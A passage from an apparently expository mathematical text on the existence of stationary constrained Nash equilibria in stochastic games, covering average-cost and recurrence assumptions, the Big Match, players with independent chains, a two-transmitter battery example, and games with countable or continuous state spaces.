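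From the original start, however, "stay out, fight" is also an equilibrium. Player 1 gets 1 by staying out and would get 0 by entering, and player 2 gains nothing by yielding because the entry state is never reached. With any ε > 0, the game sometimes starts in the entry state, where fighting gives player 2 less than yielding, so the profile is no longer an equilibrium. The same is true of every profile in which player 1 stays out and player 2 fights with probability at least ½. The perturbation therefore proves that an equilibrium exists, but it may not find every equilibrium.

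If no limit is taken, the perturbation gives equilibria with a stronger property. When every state has positive initial probability, a stationary best response must minimise the player's discounted cost from every state, because Bellman's equation provides a strategy that does so. An equilibrium for one positive initial distribution is therefore an equilibrium for all of them and from every single starting state. Such an equilibrium is called Markov perfect. "Enter, yield" is Markov perfect, but "stay out, fight" isn't, because player 2 would not fight if the game started in the entry state.

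Barakat and colleagues also assume positive initial probabilities, but they prove existence using a map on strategies rather than occupation measures. The map moves each player's action probabilities a step in the direction that increases that player's payoff fastest, then projects the result back onto the set of strategies. The map is continuous and single-valued, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, the single-valued counterpart of Kakutani's. At the fixed point, no player can improve its payoff to first order, and Barakat and colleagues show that each player's strategy must then be a best response.

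This last conclusion can fail if some state has zero initial probability. Suppose that in the entry game player 1 also chooses the reply and yields to itself with probability y, so that its payoff is 1 − x + 2xy. At x = y = 0, a small increase in x lowers the payoff and a small increase in y has no effect, so the player stays at a payoff of 1, although x = y = 1 would give 2. If the game sometimes starts in the entry state, the payoff has an additional term proportional to y, so increasing y raises the payoff. The method does not extend directly to games with limits on discounted costs, because the projection requires a fixed convex set of strategies.

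Barakat and colleagues then let the initial distribution concentrate on a single state and obtain a Markov perfect equilibrium in the limit. This step assumes that the equilibria are the same for all positive initial distributions. With constraints such as the delay limit, that is false even for one player, as in the earlier example of waiting and dropping packets. They assert the same independence for a wider class of payoffs, which are concave functions of the occupation measures. It cannot hold for the whole class either. If a smooth concave penalty, such as ten times the square of any delay above ½, replaces the delay limit in the example, the player waits in A with probability 0.4 when B has initial probability ¼, but with probability 0.1 when B has initial probability ½.

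The packet example also shows which strategy the perturbation selects when there are constraints. Suppose the game always starts in A, and we give B a small initial probability ε. The player then always waits in B, and waits in A with probability (½ − ε)/(1 − ε). As ε tends to zero, this strategy tends to one that waits half the time in A and always in B. That strategy is optimal from A, but a player who started in B would have a delay of 1, twice what is allowed.

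## Average cost and players who control separate chains

The existence proof so far covers discounted costs, which vary continuously with the players' stationary strategies because every stage has a fixed weight. A long-run average gives no weight to any finite stretch of play, so it can jump if a tiny change in a strategy eventually takes the game to states it would otherwise never reach. For average costs, Altman and Shwartz also assumed that under every stationary profile the game has only one recurrent class, possibly with some transient states that it eventually leaves for good. Singh and Hemachandra restate this assumption.

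### One recurrent class under every profile

The player in the earlier example switches from state A to state B with probability p and back with probability q, so it spends a share q/(p + q) of its time in A. As p and q both shrink towards zero, this share stays at ½ if p = q and at ⅓ if p = 2q, so no value at p = q = 0 would make it continuous there. At that point the player never moves, and the share is 1 or 0 depending on where it started.

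Such jumps cannot occur when every profile has a single recurrent class. Suppose the profiles u^m converge to u. Any limit point of the long-run shares of time that the game spends in each state under u^m satisfies the average-cost balance equations under u. Those equations have only one solution, so the shares converge to the long-run shares under u. All long-run costs are therefore continuous in the stationary strategies, and none depends on the initial state.

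The assumption must cover every stationary profile, even those no player would choose, because Kakutani's theorem requires the best-response correspondence to have a closed graph on the whole domain. It also rules out cases like Kallenberg's three-state example, in which no stationary strategy is optimal.

If every state also recurs under every profile, the seven steps of the discounted proof need little change. The share of time spent in each state is positive and continuous in the profile, so it has a positive minimum over the compact set of stationary profiles. This minimum replaces (1 − α)η(s) as the lower bound on z_i(s) in the domain D_i, so every measure in D_i again determines a strategy.

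Perturbing η doesn't help with transient states, because they have no long-run weight whatever η is. Instead, one can take an equilibrium u^α of the discounted game for each α and let α tend to 1. Some subsequence of these profiles converges to a profile u. The discounted balance equations converge to the average-cost ones, which have only one solution under u, so the discounted costs of u^α tend to the average costs of u. The same holds for any deviation. If the Slater condition holds for average costs, it also holds for discounted costs once α is close enough to 1. If there were a feasible and profitable deviation from u, mixing in a small share of a safe measure as before would give one from u^α for some α near 1. This would contradict u^α being an equilibrium, so u is an equilibrium for average costs. Zhang (2019), in *Discrete-Time Constrained Average Stochastic Games with Independent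 State Processes*, credits this "vanishing discount" approach with extending the theorem of Altman and Shwartz to countably many states.

### The Big Match

The best-known example of what can go wrong without the assumption is the Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957. It has no constraints, and the two players have opposed interests. At each stage player 2 chooses 0 or 1 and player 1 tries to predict the choice, earning a point if the prediction is correct. The game continues as long as player 1 predicts 0. Once player 1 predicts 1, later choices have no effect. Player 1 then earns a point at every later stage if that prediction was correct, and no more points if it was wrong.

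Suppose player 1 predicts 1 with a fixed probability x at every stage. Its long-run payoffs are as follows.

| | Player 2 always chooses 0 | Player 2 always chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x > 0, however small | 0 | 1 |

If x is positive, player 1 is certain to predict 1 at some stage, and the average payoff then depends only on whether that prediction was right. If x is zero, player 1 never predicts 1. The payoff is therefore discontinuous at x = 0, and so is player 2's best response, which is to choose 0 when x is positive and 1 when x is zero.

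The game has no stationary equilibrium. If player 2 chooses 1 with probability y, player 1 can earn y by always predicting 1 and 1 − y by always predicting 0, so player 1's payoff in a stationary equilibrium would have to be at least ½. But the table shows that player 2 can hold player 1's payoff to zero whatever stationary strategy player 1 uses.

With discounting, the game has a stationary equilibrium. Player 2 chooses 0 and 1 with equal probability, which gives an expected payoff of ½ at every stage whatever player 1 does. If player 1 predicts 1 with probability x, its discounted payoff is (1 − x)(1 − α)/(1 − α(1 − x)) when player 2 always chooses 0, and x/(1 − α(1 − x)) when player 2 always chooses 1. Both equal ½ when x = (1 − α)/(2 − α), which is 1/11 for α = 0.9 and about 0.01 for α = 0.99. As α tends to 1, x tends to 0, and when x is 0, player 2 can hold player 1's average payoff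 to 0 by always choosing 1. So the limit of the discounted equilibria is not an equilibrium for average costs, and the argument with α tending to 1 fails.

Player 1 can do better by remembering player 2's past choices. Blackwell and Ferguson showed in 1968 that it can guarantee an average as close to ½ as it likes. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) presents such a strategy. Let m be the number of times player 2 has chosen 0 minus the number of times it has chosen 1, and let M be a large fixed number. Player 1 predicts 1 with probability 1/(m + M + 1)². With M = 9, this probability starts at 1/100. It falls while player 2 mostly chooses 0, since predicting 0 then earns points. If player 2 has chosen 1 five more times than 0, the probability rises to 1/25, because a prediction of 1 is then more likely to be correct. No strategy that depends only on the state and the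 stage number guarantees player 1 a positive average.

Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025), in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory*, study how much memory this takes. If player 1 summarises the past in one of finitely many memory states and player 2 can see which, player 1 cannot guarantee more than zero in the long run. However, player 1 can get within any ε > 0 of ½ if the number of memory states used grows like the logarithm of the number of stages. The result for growing memory holds in every finite two-player zero-sum stochastic game. Hansen and colleagues also note that irreducible games, in which no part of the state space becomes unreachable, have near-optimal stationary strategies.

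The payoff player 1 can guarantee also depends on how the long-run average is defined. *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges* (2026) considers every weighting of the stages that stays the same when all stages shift by one. For any strategy of player 1, even one with unlimited memory, player 2 has a reply that brings the payoff close to zero under some such weighting.

Much less is known about games with several recurrent classes when there are more than two players. Nicolas Vieille proved in 2000 that every two-player game with average payoffs has an ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating, for every ε > 0. In *Stochastic games on a product state space*, Flesch, Schoenmakers and Vrieze (2009) called whether this holds for more players the most challenging open problem in the field, and named the discontinuity of the average payoff in stationary strategies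 as the main difficulty.

Even under recurrence conditions, a player may need memory if it must meet its limits whatever the opponent does. The earlier courier, for example, has no fixed delivery probability that meets both limits against every customer, but a courier who adjusts to its count of past misses can meet both in the long run, by Blackwell's theorem on repeated games with several payoffs. The optimal strategies in Shimkin's *Stochastic Games with Average Cost Constraints* (1994) are also non-stationary, even though the game satisfies recurrence conditions and only one player has limits. In a constrained Nash equilibrium, a strategy only has to meet the limits against what the others actually play.

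### Players with their own chains

In the 2008 model of Altman and colleagues, each player i has its own state s_i, which changes to s_i′ with probability p_i(s_i′ | s_i, a_i) when the player takes action a_i. No other player affects these transitions. The costs, including those subject to limits, may depend on all players' states and actions. In the wireless example, a terminal's state describes its radio channel, which the terminal can influence by turning its antenna. Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines had already used games of this kind to study power control. They found approximate equilibria for large populations but did not prove that an exact one exists.

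Each player sees only its own states and past actions. It does not observe its costs, since these could help it estimate what the others are doing. Because the initial states are also independent, each player's state and action at every stage are independent of the other players', whatever strategies they use.

By the theorem, a stationary constrained Nash equilibrium exists under two further assumptions: each player's chain has one recurrent class under each of that player's stationary strategies, and the strong Slater condition holds.

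Let z_j be player j's long-run occupation measure. Player i's averaged costs are

c_i^k(s_i, a_i; z_−i) = Σ c_i^k(s, a) Π_(j≠i) z_j(s_j, a_j),

where the sum runs over the states and actions of all the other players. With these costs, the objective and the limits of player i's linear program have the same form as before. The weights z_i(s_i, a_i) are again non-negative and add up to one, and the balance equations are

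z_i(s_i) = Σ_(s_i′,a_i) p_i(s_i | s_i′, a_i) z_i(s_i′, a_i) for every s_i.

When each player controls a separate chain, player i's balance equations contain only player i's own transition probabilities, so their solutions form a polytope Z_i that does not depend on the other players' strategies. Those strategies still change player i's objective and cost limits. When the players controlled one state together, they also appeared in the balance equations.

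This simplifies the fixed-point argument. The product of the polytopes Z_1, …, Z_n is a compact convex domain that contains only occupation measures. The other players' behaviour in states they never visit does not matter here, so the map can go directly from measures to measures. It does not need to pass through strategies or use the larger domain that Altman and colleagues use.

If each player's constraints involve only its own states and actions, as with a limit on average transmission power, its feasible set is a polytope that does not depend on the other players' strategies. Every measure in the polytope is a mixture of its finitely many vertices, and each player's cost is linear in its own measure. The game is therefore equivalent to a finite one-shot game whose pure strategies are the vertices, and it has an equilibrium by Nash's 1950 theorem. The Slater condition is unnecessary as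 long as each player has a feasible strategy.

### Independent chains that stay in step

The averaged costs rely on a product formula, in which the share of time that player 1 is in one state while player 2 is in another equals the product of the two separate shares. Independence implies that the probabilities multiply at any single stage, but the average of these products over time does not always equal the product of the averages.

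Suppose two transmitters each alternate between sending and resting, and both start by sending. They collide whenever they send, which is at ½ of the stages, but the formula gives ¼ because each sends half the time. If one had started by resting, they would never collide. Each chain has a single recurrent class, but that class has period 2, meaning that the chain can return to a state only after an even number of stages.

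The two chains together have two recurrent classes, one in which they are in step and one in which they are not. Flesch and colleagues show that the number of recurrent classes in a product of recurrent chains equals the greatest common divisor of their periods, so there is only one class if the periods have no common factor greater than one. The game can therefore have several recurrent classes even when each player's chain has only one.

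It is sufficient to assume in addition that each player's chain is aperiodic (has period 1) under every stationary strategy. Each player's state probabilities under a stationary strategy then converge to their long-run shares from any initial state. Zhang uses this convergence to prove the product formula when one player deviates to any strategy based on its own history and the others play stationary strategies. The deviator's own state probabilities need not converge. At stage t, replacing the others' actual state probabilities with their long-run shares changes the deviator's expected cost by at most a constant times ρ^t, for some ρ < 1. These errors have a finite sum, so their average over the stages tends to zero.

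The 2008 theorem, as published, does not explicitly require aperiodicity. Like the preprint, it requires each player's state process to be "an irreducible Markov chain with one ergodic class (and possibly some transient states)". Some authors use "ergodic" only for aperiodic chains, and under that reading the product formula holds. Flesch and colleagues, however, allow an ergodic set to have any period. According to Zhang, the finite-state theorem needs only "the standard ergodicity condition", which does not settle whether the chains must be aperiodic.

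If periodic chains are allowed, the theorem is false, even without limits. Suppose both players start by sending. Player 1 has no choice and alternates between sending and resting. Player 2 must rest after each transmission. While resting, it can either return to sending at the next stage or linger, which gives it only a probability of ½ of returning then. Player 2 earns 1 for a transmission that gets through and 0 for one that collides.

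A stationary strategy for player 2 is a probability r of returning, from ½ to 1. Its chain has one recurrent class for every r, and it sends at a rate of r/(1 + r). If r = 1, it stays in step with player 1 and every transmission collides, so it earns 0. If r < 1, its chain is aperiodic and half its transmissions get through, so it earns r/(2(1 + r)). This approaches ¼ as r tends to 1 but never reaches it, so player 2 has no best stationary strategy. With memory, it can do better than any stationary strategy by lingering until it has rested for one extra stage, then returning promptly every time. All its later transmissions get through and it earns ½. Since player 1 has only one strategy, this game has no stationary equilibrium.

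If player 2 could see player 1's state, it could linger whenever both were resting and return promptly otherwise, without needing memory. Flesch and colleagues study games with separate chains in which every player sees all states and actions. They prove that, without limits, such games always have an equilibrium for average payoffs, even if a player's own chain has several recurrent classes, though the equilibrium may not be stationary. Their 2008 paper *Stochastic Games on a Product State Space* assumed aperiodic chains, and the 2009 sequel removed that assumption. In two-player zero-sum games, both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the joint state.

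Chains are not periodic in continuous time, because a chain that waits an exponentially distributed time in each state cannot stay synchronized with another. Zhang and Zou (2022) study the continuous-time version of the model in *Constrained average stochastic games with continuous-time independent state processes*.

Discounting made the problem easier when the players shared one state, but it makes it harder when they control separate chains and have private information, because the early stages still count toward the total cost. Suppose a transmitter can send only with a full battery, starts with one and sends whenever it can. It will send at the first stage and not at the second. A rival who cannot see the battery still knows this, and does best to wait at the first stage and send at the second. The rival's best response therefore depends on the stage number. Zhang noted in 2019 that nobody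 had established an equilibrium for the discounted version, and therefore proved the average-cost theorem directly instead of letting a discount factor tend to 1.

### Two transmitters with batteries

The average-cost game between two such transmitters is small enough to solve by hand. Each player's battery is full or empty. A player with a full battery can send or wait, and sending empties the battery. An empty battery refills with probability ½ at each stage. Neither player sees the other's battery. If only one player sends, that player earns 1. If both send, they collide and each loses 3. A player who doesn't send earns nothing.

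Let x_i be player i's sending rate, the share of all stages at which it sends. In the long run its battery must refill as often as it empties. If z_i(empty) is the share of time with an empty battery, then ½ z_i(empty) = x_i, so the battery is empty for a share 2x_i of the time and full for the remaining 1 − 2x_i. The probability of sending with a full battery is therefore

u_i(send | full) = x_i/(1 − 2x_i).

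This probability cannot exceed one, so x_i lies between 0 and ⅓. The polytope Z_i is a line segment, with the weights x_i on sending, 1 − 3x_i on waiting with a full battery and 2x_i on having an empty one. An empty battery can stay empty for another stage, so the chain is aperiodic if the player sends with positive probability. If the player never sends, the battery eventually stays full, which is also a single aperiodic class. The product formula therefore holds for every pair of stationary strategies, and the collision rate is x_1x_2. Player i's payoff is

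x_i(1 − x_j) − 3x_i x_j = x_i(1 − 4x_j).

If the other player's rate x_j is below ¼, player i wants to send as often as possible, at rate ⅓. If x_j is above ¼, it wants never to send, and at x_j = ¼ it is indifferent. There are three equilibria:

- (¼, ¼), in which both players send with probability ½ when their batteries are full and both have payoff 0;
- (⅓, 0), in which player 1 sends whenever it can and earns ⅓, while player 2 never sends and earns nothing;
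- (0, ⅓), with the roles reversed.

The endpoints of the two segments are the pure strategies of the equivalent one-shot game, which has these payoffs:

| | Player 2 never sends | Player 2 sends whenever full |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 never sends | 0, 0 | 0, ⅓ |
| Player 1 sends whenever full | ⅓, 0 | −1/9, −1/9 |

In its mixed equilibrium, each player chooses the policy "send whenever the battery is full" with probability ¾. That policy has a sending rate of ⅓, so the player's average sending rate is ¾ · ⅓ = ¼, the same as sending with probability ½ each time the battery is full. The two probabilities differ because a player who sends more often has a full battery less often.

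The equilibrium (¼, ¼) depends on what the players can observe. Suppose player 1 could see player 2's battery. At this equilibrium, player 2's battery is full with probability ½ at each stage, independently of whether it was full at the stage before. Player 1 could therefore choose to send exactly when its own battery was full and player 2's was empty. It would still send at a rate of ¼ but would never collide, so its payoff would rise from 0 to ¼.

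### A cap on each rate and a limit on collisions

Suppose each player must keep its sending rate at or below 1/5. This constraint is playerwise because neither player's limit depends on what the other does. If x_j is at most 1/5, then 1 − 4x_j is at least 1/5, so each player wants to send as much as its cap allows. The only equilibrium is (1/5, 1/5), in which each player sends with probability ⅓ when its battery is full. Both players earn 1/5 · 1/5 = 1/25, more than the zero they earn at (¼, ¼). The caps remove the two lopsided equilibria because a player at its cap no longer sends often enough to make the other stay silent.

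A limit on collisions affects the game differently. Suppose both players face the constraint x_1x_2 ≤ 1/25. This constraint is shared, so if one player meets it the other does too. Staying silent is safe whatever the other does, so the Slater condition holds with a margin of 1/25. Player i's best responses are now

- the smaller of ⅓ and 1/(25x_j), if x_j is below ¼ (and ⅓ if x_j = 0);
- any rate from 0 to 4/25, if x_j = ¼;
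- 0, if x_j is above ¼.

If the collision limit is tight and both rates are at most ¼, neither player can send more, and neither gains by sending less. So every pair with x_1x_2 = 1/25 and both rates between 4/25 and ¼ is an equilibrium. The lower bound follows from the upper one, because if one rate were below 4/25, the other would have to exceed ¼. The pairs (⅓, 0) and (0, ⅓) are still equilibria, since they involve no collisions, but (¼, ¼) is no longer feasible because its collision rate is 1/16.

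There are no other equilibria. If the limit is slack and both rates are positive, each player must be sending at rate ⅓ or be indifferent, and every such pair of rates violates the limit. If the limit is tight and one rate exceeds ¼, the other player does better by not sending.

Along the continuum, player i earns x_i(1 − 4x_j) = x_i − 4/25. At (1/5, 1/5) each player again earns 1/25, but at (¼, 4/25) player 1 earns 9/100 and player 2 earns nothing. The player who sends more leaves the other less of the collision allowance, and the other cannot send more in response without exceeding the limit. Finding a fixed point therefore gives only one of infinitely many ways to divide the allowance.

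Finally, suppose the limit on collisions is zero. If player j sends at any positive rate, player i must stay silent to meet the limit, and even then has no slack, so the Slater condition fails. Player i's best response jumps from ⅓ at x_j = 0 to 0 for every x_j > 0. The earlier game between a sender and a jammer had a similar jump and no stationary equilibrium. In this game, (⅓, 0) is still an equilibrium, because player 1 cannot send more often and player 2 cannot send at all without causing collisions. By symmetry, so is (0, ⅓).

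The failure of the Slater condition does affect the continuum of equilibria. If the limit is a small ε > 0 instead of 1/25, the continuum consists of the pairs with x_1x_2 = ε and both rates between 4ε and ¼. One of these pairs is (¼, 4ε). As ε tends to zero, it tends to (¼, 0), which is not an equilibrium of the game with limit zero because player 1 would rather send at rate ⅓.

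## Infinite state spaces

The existence theorems so far assume that the game has finitely many states. A queue with no maximum length has a countably infinite number of states, and a price or a water level can take any value in an interval. The theorem for discounted costs still holds with countably many states, but its proof needs a different domain for the fixed-point map. With a continuum of states, a stationary equilibrium may not exist, even without constraints.

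### Weight that escapes to infinity

Let the states be 1, 2, 3, … In the finite proof, each player's measures come from a compact set of probability measures on state-action pairs. With infinitely many states, this set is no longer compact. For example, let z^m be a measure with all its weight on state m. As m grows, the weight on every fixed state tends to zero, so the sequence has no limit among the probability measures. The lower bound (1 − α)η(s) on the weight of each state does not make the set compact, because it fixes only a share 1 − α of the total weight, and the remaining share α can still shift to ever higher states.

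Without compactness, a fixed point need not exist. For example, the map that moves the weight on each state n to state n + 1 is continuous and takes probability measures to probability measures. A fixed point would have no weight on state 1, therefore none on state 2, and so on, so its total weight would be 0 and it could not be a probability measure.

Measures that arise from play cannot escape like this if the initial distribution η and the discount factor α are fixed. Suppose first that each player has finitely many actions in each state. Then the next state has only finitely many possible distributions from any state, and some finite set of states has almost all the probability under each of them. So we can choose finite sets Z_1 ⊆ Z_2 ⊆ … that together contain every state, such that from any state in Z_m, the next state is outside Z_(m+1) with probability at most 2^(−m), whatever the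 players do.

Let h_m be the probability that the game starts outside Z_m. The probability that it leaves Z_(m+T) during the first T stages is then at most

h_m + 2^(−m) + 2^(−m−1) + … = h_m + 2^(1−m).

All later stages have total weight α^T, so every occupation measure has weight at most h_m + 2^(1−m) + α^T outside the finite set Z_(m+T). This bound tends to zero as m and T grow. A set of measures with such a common bound is called tight, and every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a probability measure.

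The same argument works for compact sets of actions if the transition probabilities vary continuously with the actions. By Dini's theorem on decreasing sequences of continuous functions, one finite set of next states is then large enough for all actions.

For example, suppose the state starts at 1 and always moves up by two. It never returns to any state, but with α = 0.9 the first 50 stages, which only reach states up to 99, have 99.5 per cent of the weight. With average costs, the long-run share of every state is zero, so this chain has no occupation measure.

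### Two repairs for countably many states

Alvarez-Mena and Hernández-Lerma first extended the theorem of Altman and Shwartz to compact sets of actions, and then, in 2006, to countably many states with bounded costs. They approximated the infinite game by finite ones, each of which has a stationary equilibrium. Some subsequence of these equilibria converges in every state, because we can choose a subsequence that converges in state 1, a further one that also converges in state 2, and so on. For the limit to be an equilibrium, the discounted costs of the finite games must converge to those of the infinite game. To ensure this, they assumed that there are increasing finite sets Z_m, together containing every state, such that

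the largest probability of moving from a state in Z_m to a state outside Z_(m+1) tends to zero as m grows,

where the maximum is over all states in Z_m and all actions there.

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak avoid finite approximations by using the smaller domain mentioned with the finite proof, in which the players may correlate their actions. The joint occupation measures ρ(s, a) of the states and all players' actions under correlated play are the solutions of linear balance equations, so they form a convex set. This set is also compact by the bound above, although Jaśkiewicz and Nowak take compactness from work by Borkar and Manfred Schäl. Summing ρ(s, a) over the other players' actions gives a measure on player i's state-action pairs. This operation is linear and continuous, so the set M_i of these measures is also convex and compact.

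M_i contains every best response of player i. If z_i is a best response to u_−i, multiplying z_i(s, a_i) by the other players' action probabilities in s gives a joint occupation measure, and summing that measure over the others' actions gives back z_i. The best-response map therefore takes the product of M_1, …, M_n into itself. The rest of the proof follows the finite case, with the Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg theorem in place of Kakutani's, and a perturbed initial distribution again handles states with zero weight.

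### The chain that moves up by two

A corollary in a paper by Zhang and colleagues on countable games covers all games with bounded costs, but according to Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, its proof is wrong. The proof includes the claim that every transition law satisfies the condition of Alvarez-Mena and Hernández-Lerma with Z_m = {1, …, m}. The chain that always moves from x to x + 2 is a counterexample. From state m, it moves to m + 2, which is outside Z_(m+1) = {1, …, m + 1}, so the largest probability of moving from a state in Z_m to a state outside Z_(m+1) is 1 for every m.

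However, the same chain satisfies the condition with Z_m = {1, …, 2m}, because it moves from a state of at most 2m to one of at most 2m + 2. More generally, the sets constructed above satisfy the condition for every game with finite action sets, or with compact action sets and continuous transition probabilities. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak let the sets be chosen to suit the game, so their condition excludes none of the games they consider, although they write that it looks restrictive. Zhang and colleagues' mistake was therefore to fix the sets in advance. The corollary is still true, and Jaśkiewicz and Nowak prove it by their own method.

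### Unbounded costs

In a queue of unlimited length, the cost of delay may have no upper bound. Extreme states can then contribute heavily to the expected cost even if they are unlikely. This can leave a player without a best response in two ways.

In the first, a player can do nothing or choose one of the gambles m = 2, 3, 4, …. Gamble m leads with probability 1/m to a state with a reward of m − 1, and otherwise ends the game. Ignoring a discount common to all the gambles, its expected reward is (m − 1)/m, so a larger m is always better. As m grows, the chance of a reward tends to zero, so the gambles converge to doing nothing, which earns nothing.

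In the second, a player with α = ½ can collect a prize of 2^(t−1)(1 − 1/t) once, at any stage t. Its discounted value is ½(1 − 1/t), so waiting another stage is always better, but a player who waits forever gets nothing.

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak exclude both cases with a function w(s) ≥ 1 that bounds the absolute value of every cost in state s. They assume that

- the expected discounted sum of w(s_t) from stage k onwards tends to zero as k grows, uniformly over all strategies;
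- at each stage t, the part of the expected value of w(s_t) that comes from states with w(s_t) ≥ k tends to zero as k grows, again uniformly over all strategies.

The prize violates the first assumption and the gambles violate the second. When both assumptions hold, discounted costs are finite and continuous in the players' stationary strategies.

The existence proof then cuts off all costs at √m and −√m and gives a total initial probability of 1/m to the states that η leaves out. Those states add at most √m · 1/m = 1/√m to any discounted cost, so the effect of the new initial distribution disappears as m grows, even though the cut-off rises. The two assumptions ensure that the cut-off's effect also disappears. Each bounded game has a stationary equilibrium, and a limit of these equilibria is an equilibrium of the original game.

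Wessels's older condition is easier to check. It requires the expected value of w at the next stage to be continuous in the actions and at most δw(s) for some δ with αδ < 1. It also requires w to have a finite expected value under η. The bound on costs can then grow by a factor of at most δ per stage, which discounting more than offsets. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak show that this condition implies theirs, and that whether it holds can depend on the choice of w. In their example, a decision-maker moves up through the states 1, 2, 3, … and can stop in any state. Stopping in state n leads to a cost of at most n + 1 at the next stage. The natural choice is w = 1 before stopping and w equal to the largest possible cost afterwards. This w satisfies their two assumptions for every discount factor, but not Wessels's condition, because n + 1 ≤ δ cannot hold for every n. Setting w(n) = n before stopping gives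 δ = 2, which works only for α < ½. Adding a constant d to this w gives δ = 1 + 1/(1 + d), so for α = 0.9 any d above 8 is enough.

Zhang and colleagues used a stronger version, which puts the growth condition on w² instead of w. This excludes, for example, a queue with a delay cost proportional to its length if customers arrive in batches with a finite mean size but infinite variance. They also required w to tend to infinity outside finite sets of states, even if the costs are bounded. So their main theorem does not cover all transition laws and initial distributions, and the corollary on bounded costs does not follow from it.

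Under Wessels's condition, a game with unbounded costs can also be turned into one with bounded costs. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2022) describe this transformation for general state spaces in *On Approximate and Weak Correlated Equilibria in Constrained Discounted Stochastic Games*. It divides the costs in state s by w(s), multiplies the probability of moving from s to s′ by w(s′)/(δw(s)), and assigns the remaining probability to an absorbing state without costs. With the discount factor αδ, every strategy profile has the same discounted costs as in the original game, up to a common factor.

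### Strategies on a continuum of states

If the state can be any point of an interval, a stationary strategy is a function on that interval. The proof needs a topology on strategies in which every sequence has a convergent subsequence and the players' costs converge whenever the strategies do. Convergence in every state has both properties when there are countably many states, but with uncountably many we can no longer find a convergent subsequence by going through the states one by one.

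Suppose, for example, that at every stage the state is a new random number between 0 and 1, which both players see. Each player chooses left or right. Both get a reward of 2 if both choose left, 1 if both choose right, and 0 otherwise. Let u^m be the strategy that chooses left if the m-th binary digit of the state is 0 and right if it is 1. If both players use u^m, they always make the same choice and earn 1.5 on average. Neither can gain by deviating, so this is a stationary equilibrium for every m. As m grows, u^m switches between left and right on ever shorter intervals, and every subsequence fails to converge at almost every state.

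The usual solution is the narrow topology, in which strategies converge if the frequency of each action converges over every set of states, rather than in each state. Strategies that differ only on a set of states with probability zero count as the same. Every sequence of strategies then has a convergent subsequence. In the example, u^m converges to the strategy that chooses left with probability ½ in every state.

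But now the costs need not converge. If both players independently choose left with probability ½, they earn only ¼ · 2 + ¼ · 1 = 0.75. A player who switched to always choosing left would earn 1, so the limit of these equilibria is not an equilibrium. Each player's action frequencies converge, but the players' actions are no longer coordinated in the limit. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak mention an example based on similar rapidly oscillating functions to show that costs can be discontinuous and that a limit of approximate equilibria need not be an equilibrium.

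### The example of Levy and McLennan

Some discounted games on an interval have no stationary equilibrium, so a different proof could not remove this difficulty entirely. John Yehuda Levy and Andrew McLennan constructed an unconstrained game of this kind with eight players, states between 0 and 1, and finitely many actions. Its transition probabilities have densities with respect to a fixed distribution, which puts probability ½ on the state 1 and spreads the rest uniformly over the interval. Since the action sets are finite, costs and transitions are continuous in the actions.

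Levy and McLennan's result concerns equilibria from every initial state, whereas a constrained game has a fixed initial distribution η. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak show that a stationary equilibrium from η can be turned into one from every initial state if every set of states with probability zero under η also has probability zero under every transition. The states in which a player could still improve form such a set, so one can correct the strategies there without affecting play elsewhere. Levy and McLennan's game has no stationary equilibrium that holds from every initial state, so it has none from its reference distribution either.

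We can turn this game into a constrained one by giving each player a second cost that is always 0 and must not exceed 1. The Slater condition then holds with a margin of 1. So bounded costs, continuity in the actions, transition densities and the Slater condition together do not guarantee a stationary equilibrium. The example does not rule out history-dependent equilibria, or stationary equilibria in games with more structure.

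### Additive costs and transitions

One such structure is additivity. In an ARAT game (additive reward, additive transition), every cost and every transition probability is a sum with one term per player:

c_i^k(s, a) = c_i^(k,1)(s, a_1) + … + c_i^(k,n)(s, a_n),

p(· | s, a) = p_1(· | s, a_1) + … + p_n(· | s, a_n).

The total probability must be one for every combination of actions, so the total mass of each p_j can depend only on s. The transition is therefore equivalent to choosing one player at random, with probabilities that depend on the state, and letting only that player's action determine the next state.

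In the earlier example of two applications sharing a link, the transitions are additive, as if a fair coin decided which application's action determines whether the link becomes busy. But the delay costs are not additive, because on a busy link the rival's sending increases an application's delay only if that application also sends.

Researchers had known since the 1970s that discounted ARAT games without constraints have stationary equilibria under suitable conditions. François Dufour and Tomás Prieto-Rumeau extended this to constrained games in *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games*. They assume compact action sets, the Slater condition, bounded costs, and transition densities with respect to a reference distribution λ, with both costs and densities continuous in the actions. Under these assumptions, some stationary profile is a constrained equilibrium,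 even when players can deviate to history-dependent strategies. They prove this for two players and say that the proof extends easily to more.

Additivity helps in two places. First, it makes costs continuous in the narrow topology. The expected value of an additive cost depends on how often each player uses each action, not on how often particular actions coincide, so the loss of coordination in the binary-digit example would not matter.

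The densities are needed too, because the cost at a later stage also depends on that stage's state distribution, which the strategies influence. If the state stayed the same whenever a player chose left, a rapidly oscillating strategy would produce a state distribution with the same oscillations. The strategy and the distribution could then be correlated along the sequence but not in the limit. With densities, the next state's distribution averages over the oscillations, and the probability of every set of states converges.

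Second, additivity simplifies the compact convex domain, because independent players can then produce every measure in it. In the earlier example of the room with two doors, correlation produced measures that independent strategies could not. In an ARAT game, the balance equations depend only on each player's own action probabilities, so the players can replace any correlated strategy with independent ones that have the same probabilities. Each player's measure and all the costs stay the same.

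The fixed-point argument requires an initial distribution that gives positive probability to every set of states with positive probability under λ. To cover other initial distributions, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau mix in a small share of λ and let that share tend to zero, as in the finite proof.

### Approximate equilibria without additivity

Without additivity, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak prove that for every ε > 0 there is a stationary ε-equilibrium. In such a profile, each player exceeds its limits by at most ε and cannot lower its cost by more than ε through a deviation that meets its original limits. The assumptions on costs and densities are much as before, and the action sets do not depend on the state.

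The proof reduces the game to one with countably many states. It divides the state space into countably many cells such that, within a cell, the costs and the transition densities, as functions of the actions, differ by little. It then replaces them by functions that are constant on each cell and differ from the originals by less than some γ. If b bounds the absolute values of the costs, this changes each discounted cost by at most

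γ(1 − α + bα)/(1 − α),

whatever strategies the players use. With b = 1 and α = 0.9 the bound is 10γ. The new game has one state per cell, so the theorem for countable games gives a stationary equilibrium, in which each player behaves the same way throughout a cell.

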